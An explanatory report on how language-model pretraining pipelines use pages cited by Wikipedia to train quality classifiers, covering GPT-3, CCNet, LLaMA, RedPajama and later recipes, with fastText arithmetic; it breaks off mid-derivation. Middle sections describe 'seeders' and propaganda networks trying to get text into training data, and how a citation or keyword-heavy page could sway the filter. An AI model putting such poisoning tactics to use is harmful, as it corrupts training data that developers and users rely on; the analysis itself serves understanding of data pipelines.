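# Wikipedia citations as a mark of quality for web pages in language-model training data

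## How pretraining pipelines decide which web pages are good enough

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the public web, which mixes good writing with spam, shop listings and broken pages, so developers filter it before training. Some developers collected the pages that Wikipedia's editors link to as sources, trained a small program to distinguish them from random pages, and kept only the crawled pages that the program scored as similar to the cited ones. A link that a volunteer adds to a Wikipedia article can therefore have some influence, even if slight, on the text a language model learns from.

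Pretraining pipelines usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small nonprofit of the same name has built since 2008. By early 2024 the archive held more than 9.5 petabytes, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, all captured within two weeks. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, argued that the archive has become a basic building block of language-model development. Figures in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) support his view. Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three openly documented corpora.

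### Why developers filter the crawl

A crawler saves whatever it finds. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) at Facebook AI built *CCNet*, a pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl's web archive, and found that duplicated paragraphs made up 70 percent of the text in one release. Removing them also removed many navigation menus, cookie warnings and contact details, but some pages that consisted largely of keyword lists remained. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI had reported similar problems in their own first experiments in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, and cited earlier work that had found many Common Crawl documents "mostly unintelligible".

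Simple rules that take little compute remove some low-quality pages. A pipeline may drop pages that are too short, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols or lack common English words, and a language identifier can then drop pages in the wrong language. These rules don't separate careful reports from fluent filler, so developers use a quality classifier, a small model that scores every page.

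Developers who filter pages with a classifier first choose a positive set of pages they are willing to treat as examples of good text. The negative set is usually a random sample of the crawl. They train the classifier to tell the two sets apart, then use it to score every page in the crawl by how closely it resembles the positive set. In the simplest version, they discard every page that scores below a fixed threshold.

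This procedure doesn't measure quality directly. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), a study of whose websites such filters remove, puts the word "quality" in quotation marks and defines these filters by similarity to a chosen reference corpus. The negative set is a random draw from the crawl, so it contains good pages too. The classifier learns whatever separates the chosen pages from the average page, which may be accuracy but may equally be subject matter or punctuation. The choice of positive set therefore matters a great deal. To isolate its effect, Lucy and colleagues built four classifiers with the same method and negative set, varying only the positive set.

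### GPT-3's filter

The method that Lucy and colleagues reproduced came from OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that unfiltered or lightly filtered Common Crawl tended to be of lower quality than curated collections. The positive set consisted of WebText (OpenAI's earlier collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to), Wikipedia articles and a corpus of books from the web, and the negative set was unfiltered Common Crawl.

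The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each feature of a page a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The features were word counts, which the software sorted into a fixed number of slots. The classifier did not use word order, the page's author or the sites that linked to the page.

GPT-3's filter used a random draw instead of a hard threshold. For each page with score *s*, the software drew a number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if that number exceeded 1 − *s*. Brown and colleagues set the distribution's shape parameter to 9, which makes the chance of keeping a page (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. That chance was 100 percent for a perfect score of 1, about 42 percent at 0.9, under 3 percent at 0.5, and roughly one in 500 at zero. They wanted mostly high-scoring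 pages but also a few that looked unlike the positive set, and they chose 9 to match the scores that WebText itself received.

Filtering and deduplication reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text, covering 41 monthly Common Crawl releases between 2016 and 2019, to 570 gigabytes. A separate pass for near-duplicates shrank the datasets by only 10 percent on average, so the classifier presumably removed most of the text. Brown and colleagues reported that the reweighting improved the model's predictions on several kinds of text from outside the corpus. They still trusted the filtered pages less than their curated sources. Filtered Common Crawl made up about 82 percent of the available tokens (words or pieces of words) but only 60 percent of the training mix, while the model went through Wikipedia more than three times.

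### Three uses of Wikipedia

GPT-3's training data includes a set of Wikipedia articles. Later descriptions of filters also often mention Wikipedia, but the name can refer to quite different things.

GPT-3's quality classifier used Wikipedia articles themselves as positive examples, along with books and WebText. A classifier with only Wikipedia articles as positive examples would favor pages that look like encyclopedia entries.

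CCNet uses the articles in another way, without a negative set. For each of 48 languages, Wenzek and colleagues trained a simple language model on Wikipedia and measured how well it could predict each crawled page. Theirs was a 5-gram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the four tokens before it. The measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens *w*₁ … *w*_N it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(*w*ᵢ | the four tokens before *w*ᵢ) ).

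If the model gave every token on a page a probability of 1 in 200, the page's perplexity would be 200. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity, and a low value means that the page's text resembles Wikipedia's.

Wenzek and colleagues then divided each language's pages into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. They set the cut-offs separately for each language, partly because the Wikipedias differ so much in size. The Gujarati model had less than a fortieth as much training text as the English model. Journalism and other well-written material landed in the head. The tail held junk, but also legitimate writing with vocabulary unlike an encyclopedia's, such as chatty blog comments and forums full of specialist jargon. They therefore deleted no pages based on this score and let users of the data decide which to keep.

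Their tests suggest that the ranking tracked how useful the text was for training. Word vectors (numerical representations of words) that they trained on the English head scored 77.9 on a standard set of analogy questions, against 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail. They also trained BERT, a language model of that period, on text from the head, which had been chosen for its likeness to Wikipedia, and separately on Wikipedia itself. With roughly equal amounts of English text, the version trained on web pages scored higher on a test of sentence understanding, 85.0 to 82.8.

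The remaining use of Wikipedia involves the pages it cites, such as news reports, government documents, journal articles and company sites. Most are not written like encyclopedia articles. This report is about Wikipedia-reference classifiers, which use these pages as positive examples. Meta's LLaMA and the open RedPajama corpus, both from 2023, used this kind of classifier.

### A label, not a pass

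Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained a linear model to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly sampled pages, then "discarded pages not classified as references". The citations serve only as labels on the training examples. When the filter runs, the classifier scores each page from its text, without checking whether Wikipedia cites it.

If a Wikipedia article cites a bare table of rainfall figures, the table becomes one positive training example, but the classifier may still reject it when it appears in the crawl because few other positive examples look like it. The classifier can also accept an essay on pruning roses that no Wikipedia editor has linked to.

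The other possible design is to gather the pages or sites that some community has linked to and admit them outright. OpenAI built WebText, the training data for GPT-2, this way. Radford and colleagues wanted pages that people had already filtered, because filtering by hand would have cost too much. They took the outbound links from Reddit posts that had received at least three karma, the site's measure of other users' approval, and did not use a classifier to compare the pages' prose with other text. The posts yielded 45 million links, which became slightly over 8 million documents after deduplication and some cleaning.

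Reddit's links have been used both to choose pages for a corpus and to train classifiers that judge other pages. The makers of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, used pages that Reddit links to as the positive examples for a classifier, according to Lucy and colleagues. For GPT-3, OpenAI used WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to train the classifier and also added an expanded version of WebText directly to the corpus.

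The classifier is appealing largely because it yields more data. The expanded WebText contained 19 billion tokens, and the filtered Common Crawl contained 410 billion. Unlike a list of pages the community has linked to, a classifier applies the community's standards to billions of pages that nobody in the community has seen.

A drawback is that the score depends on how a page is written. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested this on three recent classifiers that rate pages for educational value. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Average scores rose on all three classifiers, and between 5 and 7 percent of the rewritten pages passed a threshold that their originals had missed. These classifiers learned from a language model's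 ratings, not from Wikipedia's links, so the experiment applies to the Wikipedia-reference classifier only by analogy. But both kinds score a page from its text alone, without information about who cites or endorses it.

Using ratings from language models is also more current practice than using the Wikipedia-reference classifier, which is slightly older. According to *MiniCPM4* (2025), positive examples are chosen mainly by language-model scores or by hand. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC and Llama 3 among the corpora and models that rely on classifier-based filtering.

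### Who would want to influence the filter

Some people publish text in the hope that future models will train on it. They are seeders, and their motives vary enormously.

Governments and their allies are one source of propaganda in web crawls. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, republishes propaganda in great volume, and the American Sunlight Project, a Washington organization, coined the term "LLM grooming" for the apparent aim of influencing language models. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

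Other seeders mean well and are open about what they are doing. In the funding proposal *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guessed that about 70 percent of fiction about AI shows it misbehaving, and estimated that about $7,000 would double the amount that shows it behaving well. He later released 5,000 machine-written novels with a friendly AI as a character. The website *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve* invites visitors to generate stories about AI that protects animals and digital minds, which are published on the open web as future training data. Essayists and public-relations professionals have also begun to write with AI readers in mind, as The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* describes. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* questions whether a lone essayist can have much influence, since one essay would have little effect if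 a model simply averages over its corpus.

Getting into Common Crawl is only the first step toward a model's training data. DFRLab counted nearly 10,000 archived pages from 2023 on a site belonging to Doppelgänger, an older Russian influence operation. When the researchers prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 with opening sentences from the site, it reproduced none of the text. It did complete an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. Such tests cannot reconstruct a training set, and a model may have trained on a page without being able to recite it. The results fit the view, which DFRLab shares, that a page must also pass the developer's own quality controls.

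A seeder therefore has reason to care whether a developer uses Wikipedia links as an admission list or as positive examples for training a classifier. Suppose someone links to one page of a seeder's site from a Wikipedia article, and the link is still there when the developer collects the links. With an admission list, that page enters the corpus, and the seeder needs another link for each further page. With a classifier, the page becomes one positive example and is not guaranteed a place in the corpus. But if that example shifted the classifier toward the seeder's vocabulary and phrasing, pages written in the same style would score slightly higher on any site, whether or not Wikipedia linked to them.

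Whether one citation can meaningfully shift what counts as "high quality" toward a seeder's own style depends on how much a single example weighs among all the others in the positive set, and on whether Wikipedia's volunteers let the link stand.

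## How a Wikipedia link becomes a training label, and which pipelines used it

Touvron and colleagues described LLaMA's Wikipedia-reference classifier in a single sentence. They did not say which snapshot (a dated copy of all Wikipedia articles) supplied the references, how many cited pages they collected, or how high a page had to score to be kept. These details matter because filtered Common Crawl pages made up 67 percent of LLaMA's training mix, compared with 4.5 percent for Wikipedia's own articles.

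Meta's description of LLaMA's training data left gaps, and anyone rebuilding the corpus had to guess how to fill them. In 2023 the company Together AI and a group of universities released RedPajama-V1, an open imitation of that data. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) later listed the gaps the team had found and how they had filled each one. It explains how a link becomes a training label much more fully than Meta's description does.

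### From a saved edit to a score

An editor who saves a link adds a web address to the article's source text. According to *MegaWika 2* (Barham, May and Van Durme, 2025), which describes a dataset of Wikipedia articles and the web pages they cite, new snapshots of Wikipedia usually come out on the first and the twentieth of each month. A pipeline that reads a snapshot finds only the links in the articles on the day it was taken, so it misses a link deleted the day before and includes a bad link deleted the day after.

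Weber and colleagues extracted 38 million addresses from the latest English Wikipedia snapshot available by April 1, 2023, and crawled 300,000 pages, fewer than one per hundred addresses. They cleaned the text with the CCNet pipeline, in what they call a moderate cleaning step, and used it to train a classifier to recognize pages of this kind. The classifier was built with fastText, a fast, simple text classifier, and looked only at single words, not their order.

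Meta used five Common Crawl releases from between 2017 and 2020 without saying which. Weber and colleagues used one from each year from 2019 to 2023. They sorted the pages into head, middle and tail with CCNet and discarded the tail. They then scored the remaining pages with the Wikipedia-reference classifier and discarded those that scored below 0.25.

A page therefore had to read at least loosely like Wikipedia, and then had to resemble the pages Wikipedia cites. It could fail at the first stage even if it looked exactly like something an editor would cite.

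Weber and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.25 to match the amount of text Meta had reported, not to mark a level of quality. LLaMA's published proportions imply about 850 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl, and RedPajama-V1 ended up with 878 billion, nearly three quarters of the whole corpus. The filter kept pages scoring 0.3, which are more like random pages than cited ones if the score is read as a probability. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they discarded pages the model did not classify as references, which suggests a threshold of 0.5, the usual cutoff for a two-way classifier. If so, the two filters used different thresholds but kept similar amounts of text because the classifiers or the crawls differed.

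RedPajama-V1 is thus good evidence of what a reasonable reading of Meta's sentence produces, but weaker evidence of what Meta did. Weber and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the corpus, and it scored 4.1 points below the LLaMA model of the same size on a broad set of tests. They attribute the gap to the number format their older chips required and to a probable mismatch between the two datasets.

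### What neither account explains

Some of the missing details would matter a great deal to someone trying to place a link. Weber and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 300,000 pages from 38 million addresses. A random draw would fairly represent what Wikipedia links to, but taking the first addresses in the file would overrepresent whichever articles or sites came first. They also describe the 300,000 as pages crawled in the main text, but as training samples in an appendix. If the samples include the negative set, fewer than 300,000 of them were cited pages.

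It is also unclear which links they counted as references. Wikipedia articles have footnotes that support particular statements, but many also end with an "External links" section, which points readers to related sites without supporting any statement. The infobox, the panel of key facts beside the text, can contain links too. Touvron and colleagues describe pages "used as references", while Weber and colleagues describe extracting addresses from the snapshot and do not mention separating citations from other links.

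To pick out citations, Barham and colleagues wrote code that recognizes Wikipedia's footnote tags and its many citation templates, though they report that it still misses several families of templates. They found 57 million web citations in English Wikipedia as of May 2024. An earlier project, WebBrain, counted 260 million in a similar body of articles, so the total evidently depends on the method.

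RedPajama's list may include every kind of Wikipedia link, not only citations. Across the fifty languages in MegaWika 2, 172 million web citations point to 87 million different addresses, or about two citations per address. If English Wikipedia has the same ratio, its 57 million citations point to roughly 29 million addresses. RedPajama's list, from a year earlier, has 38 million entries, which is more than we would expect if it included only citations. But Barham and colleagues undercount citations, and Weber and colleagues do not say whether they removed repeated addresses, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

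The source of the negative examples is even less clear. Weber and colleagues say they trained the fastText classifiers for the second version of their dataset to distinguish a high-quality source from unfiltered text in that version. But they also say the Wikipedia-reference classifier came from the first version. They don't give the number of negative examples. They also don't mention a limit on how many pages one site could contribute to the positive set, so newspapers and databases that many articles cite could supply a large share of it.

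For someone choosing seed pages, the most important of these questions may be whether a link comes from a footnote. Wikipedia applies different rules to sources and to further reading, but a pipeline that collects every URL in the snapshot treats a link listed at the end of an article the same as one cited in a footnote.

### What enters the positive set by accident

Editors link to pages for many reasons, but the training label records only that Wikipedia links to a page, so the classifier learns from all of these links in the same way. English Wikipedia articles have linked to a record label's shop page for a single CD, a radio station's home page, a software firm's documentation and individual posts on Twitter. Articles on companies usually link to the company's official site. These links help readers find the company, but the text on the linked pages is often advertising.

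Editors sometimes cite a page because it is wrong. An article about a medical hoax may link to the page that started it, so that readers can check what it claimed. The pipeline keeps the address but drops the surrounding sentence, where the editor says the claim is false, so the hoax becomes an example of good text. The same would happen when an article about a propaganda outlet links to the outlet's site. Neither recipe has a step to catch this, and I know of no count of how often it happens.

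When Barham and colleagues tried to download the pages behind those 57 million English citations, they got text for 22 million, or 39 percent. They gave each page ten seconds to respond and discarded any text shorter than 100 words. To find out why downloads had failed, they rechecked 30 pages from various languages that an earlier version of the dataset had captured and the new one had missed. Nine returned "not found" errors, seven refused access and seven failed during the download. Three returned a page shell with no content, and two worked on the second try. The last two, a product listing and a page that appeared to promote a mobile app, had too little text to keep.

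Barham and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of what the crawler did retrieve was unsuitable as source text. Some downloads were "page not found" or "forbidden" messages that the crawler took for real pages because the servers had sent them with the code for a successful request. Others held advertisements or content that was very hard to convert into plain text. On their five-point scale for rating the text, the lowest grade covers paywall notices, error messages, site menus, promotional content and link farms (pages that exist mainly to hold links). The middle grade covers cases such as a book abstract or an "about" page, where the site had probably redirected the crawler away from what the editor had cited.

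These proportions don't apply to RedPajama, which used a different crawler a year earlier, but any crawler that follows Wikipedia's links meets the same obstacles. CCNet's removal of duplicate paragraphs may have removed some of the junk, since stock error messages recur often, but it would do less about one-off promotional pages. Weber and colleagues do not report how many of the 300,000 pages survived the cleaning or what they contained.

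Some of this noise is probably harmless, because random crawled pages also contain error messages and menus, and words that are equally common in both sets don't help the classifier tell them apart. The loss of good sources may matter more. A page enters the positive set only if a crawler can open it, which favors free, simple pages that are still online over paywalled journals and old news stories, and probably favors seeders' pages too.

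The crawler also downloads whatever is at the address on the day it visits, which may not be what the editor read. If the owner has rewritten the page or sold the site since the editor cited it, the new text still gets the label.

### Who used the label after LLaMA

Other datasets reused RedPajama-V1. SlimPajama is a cleaned and further deduplicated version with 627 billion tokens, and Zyda, a later open corpus, combined SlimPajama with other datasets. The web pages they took from RedPajama-V1 had all passed the 2023 classifier, so anyone who trains on those pages is using its selection.

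A model that used RedPajama data was not necessarily trained on web pages chosen with the Wikipedia-reference classifier. Weber and colleagues list Snowflake's Arctic, Salesforce's XGen and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo among the models that used their data, but they do not say which parts Arctic and XGen used. OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, took only the scientific papers and question-and-answer posts from RedPajama-V1, and neither was selected with the classifier. The clearest cases of models trained on such pages are Weber and colleagues' own RedPajama-INCITE models, which used the full RedPajama-V1 corpus.

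RedPajama-V2, the second version of the dataset, uses the classifier to score English pages but lets users decide whether to filter by the score. It contains 113 billion documents in five languages from 84 Common Crawl releases, and Weber and colleagues left them almost unfiltered. The Wikipedia-reference score is one of 46 optional measurements they attached to the better-ranked part of the collection, which by their counts holds about 24.5 billion English documents before deduplication. The score comes from the classifier they trained for the first version, so it still depends on links that were in Wikipedia in the spring of 2023, even if editors have since removed them.

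The score covers English only. For French, German, Italian and Spanish, Weber and colleagues compared pages with Wikipedia articles instead, so a link on German Wikipedia did not affect RedPajama's classifier.

RedPajama-V2 also offers a score for resemblance to Wikipedia articles, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The two scores are easy to confuse. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), the paper on an IBM Research dataset, describes the first RedPajama classifier as identifying documents similar to "Wikipedia articles or references", but the classifier's positive examples came only from the references.

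Meta returned to the idea for Llama 3, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes only experimenting with several quality classifiers. One was a fastText model "trained to recognize if a given text would be referenced by Wikipedia", for which the paper cites the LLaMA paper. That citation gives some support to Weber and colleagues' guess that the original linear model was also fastText.

The same passage also describes a classifier that needs more compute and learned from Llama 2, the previous generation. The team wrote out its quality requirements, had Llama 2's chat model judge whether sample web pages met them, and trained a smaller model on the answers. They tested various combinations but do not say in that passage which one filtered the final corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, so it is unclear whether Llama 3 used a Wikipedia-reference classifier. For code, mathematics and languages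 other than English, they describe classifiers that rely on Llama 2's judgments and do not mention Wikipedia's links.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Later open pipelines have kept fastText but trained it on different examples. Emami Gohari and colleagues started from the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and reduced them to about 10 trillion with several filters, two of which are fastText classifiers. One of these classifiers came from DCLM, another open corpus. Its positive examples are instructions with model answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

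They trained the other themselves on 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative, and did not use human editors' links to select either half. Of the 200,000 positive examples, 190,000 were textbooks, stories and articles written by a language model, and the other 10,000 were web pages that a language model had rated highly for educational value. The negative examples were pages that the model had rated poorly, whereas Touvron and colleagues used a random sample for LLaMA.

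*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI with an unusually complete public record. The team reduced 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents to 9.7 billion with simple rules and deduplication, then scored the remaining documents with a fastText classifier. The classifier's positive examples were DCLM's plus two collections of conversations between chatbots and real or simulated people.

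The Olmo 3 pipeline uses the score to decide how often to repeat a page, as well as whether to keep it. Ettinger and colleagues divided the pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, then decided how often to repeat each tier. In one example, they drop the bottom 40 percent and repeat the top 5 percent seven times. A page that the classifier scores highly can therefore appear several times in training, which makes the choice of positive examples more important. Wikipedia links do not directly influence that choice.

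| Model or dataset | Date | Positive set | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 2023 | Pages that Wikipedia cites as references | Removal of crawled pages outside the reference class |
| RedPajama-V1 | 2023 | Pages at addresses in the English Wikipedia snapshot | Removal of pages scoring below 0.25 |
| SlimPajama, Zyda | 2023, 2024 | Same as RedPajama-V1, for the web text they inherited | Filter already in effect in the source data |
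| RedPajama-V2 | 2023 | Same classifier as RedPajama-V1 | Optional score on English pages |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Text that Wikipedia would reference, among other options | Experiments; final choice unclear |
| DCLM | 2024 | Instruction data and Reddit explanations | Removal of low-scoring pages |
| GneissWeb | 2025 | DCLM's set, plus synthetic and model-rated documents | One part of a group of filters |
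| Olmo 3 | 2025 | DCLM's set, plus chatbot conversations | Quality tiers that set how often pages repeat |

Developers who publish their methods are fairly clearly moving away from using pages cited by Wikipedia, which fits what *MiniCPM4* described as the usual practice. But this evidence comes from a few open recipes, and other developers may still use cited pages, particularly since the RedPajama scores remain free to download.

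Outsiders do not know whether the filters behind current commercial systems include a Wikipedia-reference classifier. Emami Gohari and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the training data behind leading models remained inaccessible, and that there was little information on how developers had prepared it. They included Llama 3, even though anyone can download the finished model. Weber and colleagues make the same complaint about most reports on leading models.

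### Do any corpora take the cited pages directly?

A pipeline could skip the classifier and add the pages that Wikipedia links to directly to the corpus, as OpenAI did with Reddit's links. None of the main recipes here does so. LLaMA and RedPajama-V1 use the same seven kinds of source, including Wikipedia's articles but not a collection of the pages they cite. Ettinger and colleagues list six sources for Olmo 3's main training stage, which also include Wikipedia's articles (0.04 percent of the tokens) but not the cited pages. A cited page can still enter any of these corpora through Common Crawl if it passes the same filters as every other page.

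MegaWika 2 comes closest to directly collecting the pages that Wikipedia cites. Barham and colleagues built it mainly for research on fact-checking and report writing, but also hope it will help people train and tune language models. They planned to release it without the text of the cited pages but with code to download them again. A developer who ran the code would get a set of pages selected because Wikipedia cites them, including error messages and advertisements unless the developer used the quality ratings to remove them.

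Such a collection would add many pages that other corpora lack. Of the 87 million addresses in MegaWika 2, only 1.4 million also appear in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected partly by language-model ratings. The gap overstates the disagreement between editors and language models, since FineWeb-Edu is an English corpus, the comparison counted only exact address matches, and about three quarters of the cited pages could not be scraped. Even so, a developer who wanted the pages that Wikipedia's editors chose would have to collect them separately.

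## How the classifier turns cited pages into a score

A developer who has collected cited pages and a random sample of the crawl needs a program that can tell the two apart and run on billions of pages with little computation. Weber and colleagues chose fastText. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) reports training it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor. If RedPajama's 300,000 pages averaged a thousand words each, they contained about 300 million words, so training the classifier probably took minutes.

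### One number per word

FastText gives each word in its vocabulary a vector, which is a short list of numbers. To score a page of N words, it averages the vectors *x*₁ … *x*_N of all the words on the page, counting a word twice if it occurs twice:

*y* = (1/N) · Σ *x*ᵢ

A linear layer then turns the average into two numbers, one for each label. Each number comes from multiplying the entries of *y* by a learned list of the same length, *b*, and adding up the results:

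*z*_cited = *b*_cited · *y*  and  *z*_random = *b*_random · *y*

A formula called softmax converts the two numbers into a probability that the page belongs with the cited ones:

p = exp(*z*_cited) / (exp(*z*_cited) + exp(*z*_random))

Only the difference between the two numbers matters here. It equals the log-odds of the page, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half and positive when the page looks more like the cited ones. Since averaging and the linear layer both consist of multiplying and adding, we can apply the layer to each word before averaging and get the same answer:

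log-odds = (1/N) · Σ *v*ᵢ,  where *v*ᵢ = (*b*_cited − *b*_random) · *x*ᵢ

Each word therefore has one weight, *v*, and the page's log-odds are the average of its words' weights. Zolotov and Kung (2017) proved more generally, in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, that any fastText classifier has an exact equivalent with no linear layer and as many numbers per word as there are labels, or one fewer after a small change to the last formula. With two labels, one number per word is enough, and longer vectors cannot make the classifier more accurate. The proof covers what a finished classifier can compute, not how easily training finds good weights.

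The trained Wikipedia-reference classifier is in effect a list of words, each with a number. Words that did not appear in training have no number, so fastText leaves them out of the average.

### How training sets the weights

The program goes through the labeled pages one at a time. For each page it computes p and compares it with the label *t*, which is 1 for a cited page and 0 for a random one. It then changes the weights so that the correct label becomes slightly more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, averaged over all pages. If we write the classifier with one weight per word, each step changes the weight of word *w* by

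η · (*t* − p) · (*n*_w / N),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and *n*_w is the number of times the word occurs on the page.

Suppose every weight starts at zero, so that every page scores 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. A cited page of 200 words that contains "court" four times raises the weight of "court" by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.005. If the classifier had already scored the page 0.98, the increase would have been 25 times smaller, so pages it already scores accurately barely change the weights. Random pages that contain "court" lower its weight. After many pages, a word's weight usually ends up positive if the word is more common on cited pages than on random ones, and near zero if it is equally common on both.

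FastText's training steps differ slightly from this formula because it adjusts the word vectors and the linear layer separately, and a page can slightly shift the weights of words it does not contain. In tests on product reviews and similar text, Joulin and colleagues went through the training data five times and steadily reduced the learning rate.

### A worked example

The six weights here are invented, and a real classifier would have many thousands of them.

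| Word | court | ruled | the | now | shoes | buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented weight | +1.8 | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −2.2 |

The weights for the news-like sentence "The court ruled." add up to 3.4. Dividing by its three words gives log-odds of 1.13, or a score of 0.76. The weights for the shop-like sentence "Buy the shoes now" add up to −4.6, and dividing by its four words gives log-odds of −1.15, or a score of 0.24.

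RedPajama-V1 dropped pages that scored below 0.25. A probability of 0.25 means odds of one to three, and the natural logarithm of one third is about −1.10, so the rule discards any page whose average weight is below that. The news sentence is well above this cutoff, and the shop sentence is just below it.

Now suppose the shop sells court shoes, the British term for pumps. The weights in "Buy the court shoes now" add up to −2.8 over five words, so its log-odds are −0.56, its score is 0.36, and it passes. The weight for "court" comes from reports about judges, but the classifier applies the same weight in an advertisement.

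### What the score leaves out

The classifier averages over the words on a page, so "Ruled the court" scores the same as "The court ruled." An invented news story also gets the same score as an accurate one if it uses the same words equally often.

FastText can take some account of word order by giving weights to pairs of neighboring words, so "court shoes" could have its own negative weight. Weber and colleagues used only single words. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried both in *DataComp-LM*, the paper behind the DCLM corpus, with their own positive examples. Models trained on the pages selected using word pairs scored 41.0 on their main set of tests, against 40.0 for single words, but 21.4 against 22.1 on the full set. So ignoring word order seems to do little harm.

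Like GPT-3's classifier, this one does not use a page's author or the links that point to it. A copied article on a scraper site gets the same score as the original on a newspaper's site if the extracted text is the same. Li and colleagues did test a filter that uses links. They ranked sites by PageRank, which measures how central a site is in the web's network of links, and divided the pages into five equal groups. None of the groups produced a better model than a mixture of all five. Their ranking covered whole sites and treated all links alike, so the result is weak evidence about links that Wikipedia's editors chose.

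A page's length doesn't directly affect its score because the formula divides by N. "Buy the shoes now" repeated a hundred times still scores 0.24. Short pages tend to get more extreme scores, since a few unusual words can dominate a small average. Developers who want to filter by length need a separate rule. Together AI's announcement of the dataset's second version, *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023), gives sample code for one that rejects pages under 50 words or over 10,000.

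Averaging also lets good text offset bad text. A page whose article text averages +0.3 per word could be about 42 percent advertising that averages −3 and still clear the 0.25 threshold.

A list of well-chosen words would score higher than any real article. With the invented weights, a page that only repeats the word "court" scores 0.86. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in a filter that gives each token a number based on how common it is in a corpus. Among extreme cases from 600,000 documents, the spread of these numbers identified unstructured lists of nouns, while the average mostly caught pages of blank lines, foreign text or special characters. The numbers measure frequency rather than resemblance to cited pages, but the classifier probably has a similar weakness, since an average doesn't measure how sentences fit together.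 CCNet's perplexity ranking, which takes word order into account, gave RedPajama-V1 some protection against such lists.

### What a score of 0.25 means

Ontocord, an organization that contributed to RedPajama, hosts a copy of the classifier with short instructions for computing the score. The classifier has two labels, "wiki" and "cc". The second presumably stands for Common Crawl, which would mean the negative examples came from there. FastText reports the more probable label and its probability. If that label is "cc", the user subtracts the probability from 1 to get the score. A page labeled "cc" with a probability of 0.7 scores 0.3, which was high enough for RedPajama-V1.

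A comment in Ontocord's instructions describes "wiki" pages as the ones to discard. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Together AI's sample code rejects pages that score under 0.25, and Weber and colleagues describe the same rule. Following the comment literally would keep the pages that the filter is meant to remove.

Together AI defines the score as the classifier's prediction for a document "being a Wikipedia reference". The number depends heavily on the ratio of cited to random pages in the training set, so it can't be read directly as the chance that Wikipedia cites the page. Suppose a page scores 0.25 when the training set has equal numbers of each, which means odds of one to three. With three times as many cited pages as random ones, an ideal classifier would triple the odds and give the same page 0.5. With nine random pages for every cited one, it would give the page about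 0.04. In fastText, changing the ratio adds the same constant to every word's weight, so the average of the weights on a page shifts by that constant too.

Li and colleagues used 200,000 pages of each kind. Weber and colleagues do not report their proportions, so we cannot tell how much more than average a page had to resemble the cited pages to score 0.25. A different mix of pages would have left roughly the same text in RedPajama-V1, because Weber and colleagues set the threshold to get the amount of text they wanted, and it would have moved with the scores. The proportions do matter to anyone who reuses the 0.25 threshold with a new classifier.

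A classifier trained on equal numbers of cited and uncited pages gives probabilities that are far too high for the real web, where very few pages are cited. If one crawled page in 1,000 were cited, a page with a score of 0.9 would have odds of 9 to 999, or less than a 1 percent chance that Wikipedia cites it. The score is therefore useful mainly for ranking pages by how closely they resemble cited ones.

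### Cited pages among the random ones

A random sample of the crawl contains some pages that Wikipedia cites, though probably few, and the training procedure labels them as negatives. Even if the August 2026 crawl included all 87 million addresses that Barham and colleagues counted, they would make up only about 4 percent of its pages. The share could be higher if a pipeline had already removed junk from the sample.

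The harm they do is limited, as some arithmetic shows. Let *r* be how many times more often a text of some kind occurs among cited pages than among uncited ones. With equal numbers of positives and negatives and no mistakes in the labels, an ideal classifier gives the page odds of *r*. If a share *a* of the negatives are really cited pages, the odds become

*r* / (1 − *a* + *a* · *r*).

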